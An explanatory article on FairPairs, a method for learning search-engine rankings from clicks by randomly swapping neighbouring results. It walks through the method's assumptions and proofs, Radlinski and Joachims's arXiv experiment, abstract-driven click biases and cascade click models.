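Osmot needed a hand-set minimum on its rank weights because nearly every preference it learned from favoured a lower result over a higher one. FairPairs removes this imbalance from the data itself by swapping neighbouring results at random, so that each appears below the other equally often. It then compares how often people click each result when it is in the lower position.

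For every search, the engine does the following:

1. It takes the results in their usual order.
2. It tosses a coin to choose between two pairings. One pairs the first result with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. The other leaves the first result alone and pairs the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on.
3. For each pair, it tosses another coin to decide whether to swap the two results.
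4. It shows the page and records the clicks.
5. Each click on the lower result of a pair counts as one vote for that result over the one above it.

FairPairs needs both pairings because either one alone would leave out half of the pairs of neighbouring results. No result moves more than one place. The top result keeps its place in 75 per cent of views, because it has a partner only half the time and the two are swapped in half of those cases. Even so, if there are more than ten results, the first ten appear in their usual order in only one search in 32.

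FairPairs doesn't count clicks on the upper result in a pair. Radlinski and Joachims think counting them would mostly work too, but people usually read from top to bottom, so someone who clicks the upper result may not have looked at the lower one. Unlike the rule Joachims proposed in 2002, FairPairs counts a click on the lower result even if the person also clicked the upper one.

Suppose an engine usually ranks document *a* just above document *b*, although *b* is more relevant. The invented figures below show the clicks after 100 views of each order.

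| Order shown | Clicks on upper result | Clicks on lower result |
|---|---|---|
| *a* above *b* | 30 (*a*) | 12 (*b*) |
| *b* above *a* | 40 (*b*) | 6 (*a*) |

In the usual order, *a* gets 30 clicks and *b* gets 12, which makes *a* look better. FairPairs compares the clicks each document gets in the lower place, 12 for *b* and 6 for *a*, so *b* wins. The 2002 rule would also have favoured *b* in the usual order, but would have done so even if *a* were the better document. No ranking can satisfy every FairPairs vote, but putting *b* first violates 6 votes, while putting *a* first violates 12.

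This is too little data to conclude with confidence that one document is better, because equally good documents would produce a gap this large about one time in five, by Fisher's exact test. Collecting 100 views of each order takes about 400 searches for the same query, because *a* and *b* are paired in only half of them.

### Two assumptions about clicks

Radlinski and Joachims prove that this comparison favours the more relevant document, whatever form presentation bias takes, if two assumptions hold.

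The document identity assumption is that clicks depend on how relevant the documents are, and not on which documents they are. Let *d*₁ be the upper result in a pair and *d*₂ the lower one, with **d**↑ standing for the results above the pair and **d**↓ for those below it. Replacing each *d* with *r*, for relevance, should leave the probability of a click on *d*₂ unchanged:

P(*d*₂ | **d**↑, (*d*₁, *d*₂), **d**↓) = P(*d*₂ | **r**↑, (*r*₁, *r*₂), **r**↓)

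With the rest of the page held fixed, this probability can be shortened to *p*(*r*₁, *r*₂), where the upper result's relevance comes first.

The relevance score assumption compares two effects of replacing *a* with the more relevant *b*. The item relevance score is the increase in clicks on the lower place when *b* replaces *a* there, under the same upper result *x*:

δ_rel = *p*(*r_x*, *r_b*) − *p*(*r_x*, *r_a*)

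The ignored relevance score is the change in clicks on the lower result, *y*, when *b* replaces *a* above it:

δ_ign = *p*(*r_b*, *r_y*) − *p*(*r_a*, *r_y*)

The proof assumes that δ_rel > δ_ign, meaning that a result's own relevance affects its clicks more than the relevance of the result above it does. The ignored relevance score can be negative, if a good result draws clicks away from the one below, or positive, if a poor result makes people give up before they reach the next one.

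### Proving that the better document wins

FairPairs compares *p*(*r_a*, *r_b*), the click rate on *b* below *a*, with *p*(*r_b*, *r_a*), the click rate on *a* below *b*. To relate these to the two scores, consider a hypothetical pair in which both documents are exactly as relevant as *a*. Subtracting its lower click rate, *p*(*r_a*, *r_a*), from both terms leaves the difference unchanged:

*p*(*r_a*, *r_b*) − *p*(*r_b*, *r_a*)
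= [*p*(*r_a*, *r_b*) − *p*(*r_a*, *r_a*)] − [*p*(*r_b*, *r_a*) − *p*(*r_a*, *r_a*)]
= δ_rel − δ_ign

The first bracket is the item relevance score, since only the lower document changes, and the other is the ignored relevance score, since only the upper document changes. The result is positive by assumption, so people click *b* in the lower position more often than they click *a* there. By the same argument, the difference would be negative if *a* were more relevant and zero if the two were equally relevant.

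In the invented example, suppose people would click the lower document of the hypothetical pair 5 per cent of the time. The item relevance score is then 12 − 5 = 7 points and the ignored relevance score is 6 − 5 = 1 point. Their difference, 7 − 1 = 6 points, is the difference measured by FairPairs.

The rest of the page varies too, because FairPairs also swaps other pairs. The result still holds on average over these variations, as long as each one is as likely with one document of the pair on top as with the other. FairPairs ensures this by tossing a separate coin for each pair, so a search engine can test all the pairs on a page at once.

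Position doesn't affect the proof's conclusion because both click rates come from the same place on the page, where trust in the engine or reluctance to scroll affects both documents equally. Position can still change the size of the difference. Two documents whose click rates differ by six points near the top of the page might differ by only one point if they appeared further down. The votes therefore indicate which document is better, but not how much better it is.

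The proof is short because the relevance score assumption is nearly the conclusion. Once clicks depend only on relevance, the assumption amounts to saying that people click the better document more often than the worse one when each is in the lower place. It would fail if, for example, *b* were better but most people gave up after seeing *a*, so that *b* got 3 per cent of clicks below *a* while *a* got 5 per cent below *b*. Whether people behave like this is an empirical question.

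### From pairs to a whole ranking

A second theorem concerns what a program would learn from these votes. Let *n_ij* be the number of times people saw document *i* directly below document *j* as its partner. Let *p_ij* be the observed click rate on *i* in those views, and *P_ij* the true rate. Define ε as half of the smallest gap |*P_ij* − *P_ji*| for any pair. The theorem requires enough data that, for every pair:

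- |1 − *n_ji* / *n_ij*| < ε, so that the two orders appear almost equally often
- |*p_ij* − *P_ij*| < ε/2, so that the observed click rates are close to the true ones

It also assumes that no two documents are equally relevant and that the program can produce the perfect ranking. Under these conditions, a program that violates as few votes as possible will return that ranking. The correct order of any pair violates fewer votes than the wrong order, as with the 6 and 12 votes in the example, so a ranking with any pair in the wrong order violates more votes in total than the perfect ranking.

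These conditions are demanding. If *a* and *b* were the closest pair, ε would be 0.03, and it would take roughly 8,500 views of each order to be 95 per cent sure that the two counts were within 3 per cent of each other. A program might well find the right ranking with much less data, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

The theorem also requires data on every pair, which swapping neighbours cannot supply. Ten results form 45 pairs, and only nine are neighbours. Radlinski and Joachims suggest occasionally inserting random documents into the results, although they expect that more efficient strategies exist. They add that far fewer comparisons may be enough if relevance is transitive, meaning that if *a* beats *b* and *b* beats *c*, then *a* beats *c*. The nine neighbouring comparisons could then confirm that a ranking is correct. To fix a bad ranking, though, the engine would have to update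 it repeatedly, and a misplaced document would move up only gradually. A document that the engine never returned for the query would get no votes.

### The fiftieth result on arXiv

Radlinski and Joachims tested their assumptions on their arXiv search engine, which ran on Osmot and covered about 350,000 articles. For about three months, Osmot applied FairPairs to the results it showed to people who didn't know about the experiment. It recorded 44,399 queries from 13,304 internet addresses, and 48,976 clicks.

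Nobody had judged the relevance of these articles, so Radlinski and Joachims assumed that the fiftieth result for a query was, on average, less relevant than the first few. If the query had more than fifty results, Osmot swapped the fiftieth with a randomly chosen one from the top eight after FairPairs made its swaps. The fiftieth result therefore appeared sometimes above and sometimes below each of the engine's top results. The analysis covered queries with at least one click.

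To measure the item relevance score, the researchers kept the upper result the same and compared how often people clicked the result below it when that was a top result and when it was the fiftieth. People clicked the fiftieth result significantly less often, so the score was positive.

They measured the ignored relevance score by putting the fiftieth result in the upper place instead. People then clicked the result below it slightly less often, so the score was positive, which works against FairPairs. Radlinski and Joachims suggest that some searchers stopped reading when they reached such a poor result. The ignored relevance score was much smaller than the item relevance score, however, and it shrank quickly further down the page, while the item relevance score did not. The relevance score assumption held in this experiment.

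The last test made the same comparison as FairPairs. In pairs where the fiftieth result and a top result swapped places, people clicked the lower position less often when it held the fiftieth result than when it held the top one. The difference was significant for each of the top five results, and the pattern looked similar for the next three. Most people could see some of these results only by scrolling.

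The experiment is good evidence that FairPairs can tell a very poor result from a good one regardless of position. It is weaker evidence that FairPairs can tell neighbouring results apart, since they are usually much closer in relevance. Both scores shrink as the two documents become more alike, and the experiment does not show that the item relevance score remains larger.

One test used real neighbours. Among the engine's top three results, people clicked the lower place more often when it held the result that the engine usually ranked higher. The difference was significant when the researchers combined the pair of first and second results with the pair of second and third. They conclude that the engine ranked its top three results correctly on average. This is plausible, but it assumes that FairPairs works, so it isn't an independent check of the method. All these figures also combine many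 queries, and FairPairs could be right on average but wrong for a particular query.

In their introduction, Radlinski and Joachims write that FairPairs agrees with human relevance judgments, but the evidence comes from the laboratory study of students using Google, which did not use FairPairs. The researchers measured how often students clicked only the lower of two neighbouring results. Students did so more often when judges considered the lower result more relevant than the upper one, and the difference was significant for five of the nine pairs of neighbouring positions. This supports the idea behind FairPairs, but the comparison is between different pairs of documents, so it doesn't test what happens when the same two documents change places.

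### Biases that move with the document

Swapping cannot cancel the effect of an abstract, because the abstract moves with its document. If an irrelevant page has an appealing title, people will click it too often in either position, and FairPairs will record too many votes for it. Radlinski and Joachims discuss this problem under the relevance score assumption, but it also breaks the document identity assumption, since two equally relevant documents would attract different numbers of clicks. They recommend writing abstracts that do not favour particular documents, or also considering how long people spend on the page they clicked.

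Later studies found that the problem is real. In *Beyond Position Bias*, presented at the 2010 World Wide Web conference, Yue, Roehrig and Patel studied attractive results on a commercial search engine and found substantial evidence that people favoured results with more bold terms in their titles. White and Horvitz (2013), in *Captions and Biases in Diagnostic Search*, identify the engine as Google and explain that "attractive" meant having more terms in bold.

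White and Horvitz studied people searching for the causes of medical symptoms. These searchers were significantly more likely to click a result if its abstract contained alarming terms such as "heart attack", regardless of its rank. An engine that learns from those clicks may rank alarming pages higher, where they will receive still more clicks. White and Horvitz found that results mentioning serious conditions were typically near the top already. Because the abstracts often didn't match the pages they described, the researchers attribute much of the high ranking to clicks on the abstracts.

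They recommend giving less weight to clicks that seem to come from anxiety. Such clicks may not all be errors, because a person with chest pain may want to read about heart attacks even if the pain probably has another cause. A search engine's designers would have to decide whether relevance means what people want to read or what would inform them best.

This kind of bias appears in the ratings of human judges as well as in clicks. White and Horvitz describe a 2012 study by Ieong and colleagues, which found that the website a result came from could reverse people's preference between abstracts about a quarter of the time.

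FairPairs also undercounts documents that people skip because they already know them. Radlinski and Joachims doubt that this matters much, because people often revisit web pages, but they accept that it may limit FairPairs on specialised collections. Their own test collection may be an example, since researchers often know the main papers in their field.

FairPairs also does not use query chains. It compares documents only when they are next to each other on the same page, so it cannot fairly compare a result from one query with a result from a reworded one. Radlinski and Joachims describe extending it to do so as "an interesting challenge".

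### Correcting for position with a model

An alternative to testing every pair is to estimate how position affects clicks and correct for it. Researchers have proposed several models of this effect, and some have tested them by changing the order of real search results. Craswell and Taylor (2008) did this on a major search engine in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*. They found that a "cascade" model, in which people read from top to bottom and leave as soon as they see a worthwhile document, best explained clicks near the top.

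FairPairs works correctly if people follow this model. Let *r_a* and *r_b* be the chances that a searcher finds *a* and *b* worthwhile. Someone who reaches the pair clicks the lower document only after rejecting the upper one, so the difference between the two lower click rates is:

(1 − *r_a*) *r_b* − (1 − *r_b*) *r_a* = *r_b* − *r_a*

This is positive whenever *b* is better. The cascade model also predicts a negative ignored relevance score, because a better upper document leaves fewer people to click the lower one. On arXiv this score was positive, and people often clicked several results for the same query, so the model doesn't describe those searchers well. A correction based on the model could have been wrong for them, while FairPairs relied only on the weaker relevance score assumption.

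People also don't always read from top to bottom. The blogger glinden (2010), in *Google on presentation bias in search*, highlights an observation from *Beyond Position Bias* that people click the last result on a page much more than expected, because they often jump to the bottom. A cascade model would miss this, but FairPairs would not need to model it, since it randomly chooses which document in the last pair appears at the bottom.

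A model needs fewer swaps than FairPairs. An engine can estimate the effect of position from a small share of its searches and apply the correction to all of them, whereas FairPairs needs data on both orders of every pair it compares. But using a model this way assumes that the effect carries over from one query to another. That may be wrong, because someone looking for the Greyhound bus route map has little reason to read past the first good result, while someone researching a topic might read the whole page.

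Models still need some changes in position. Suppose an engine always shows *a* first and *b* second, and people click them 30 and 12 per cent of the time. This could mean that everyone looks at both and *a* is much better, or that the two are equally good but only 40 per cent of those who look at *a* also look at *b*. Researchers could not tell which is true from more clicks on the same page unless they made further assumptions, for example that *b* is as relevant as some similar document that appears elsewhere.

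A search engine's ordinary ranking updates also change some documents' positions, but not at random. A document usually moves up because there is some reason to think it is better. A rise in clicks could then come from the new position or from whatever led to the move, such as a recent event that made the document more relevant. Researchers are still working on click models, and Joachims was on the committee for Hager's (2026) doctoral thesis about them, *Advancing Neural Click Models for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*.
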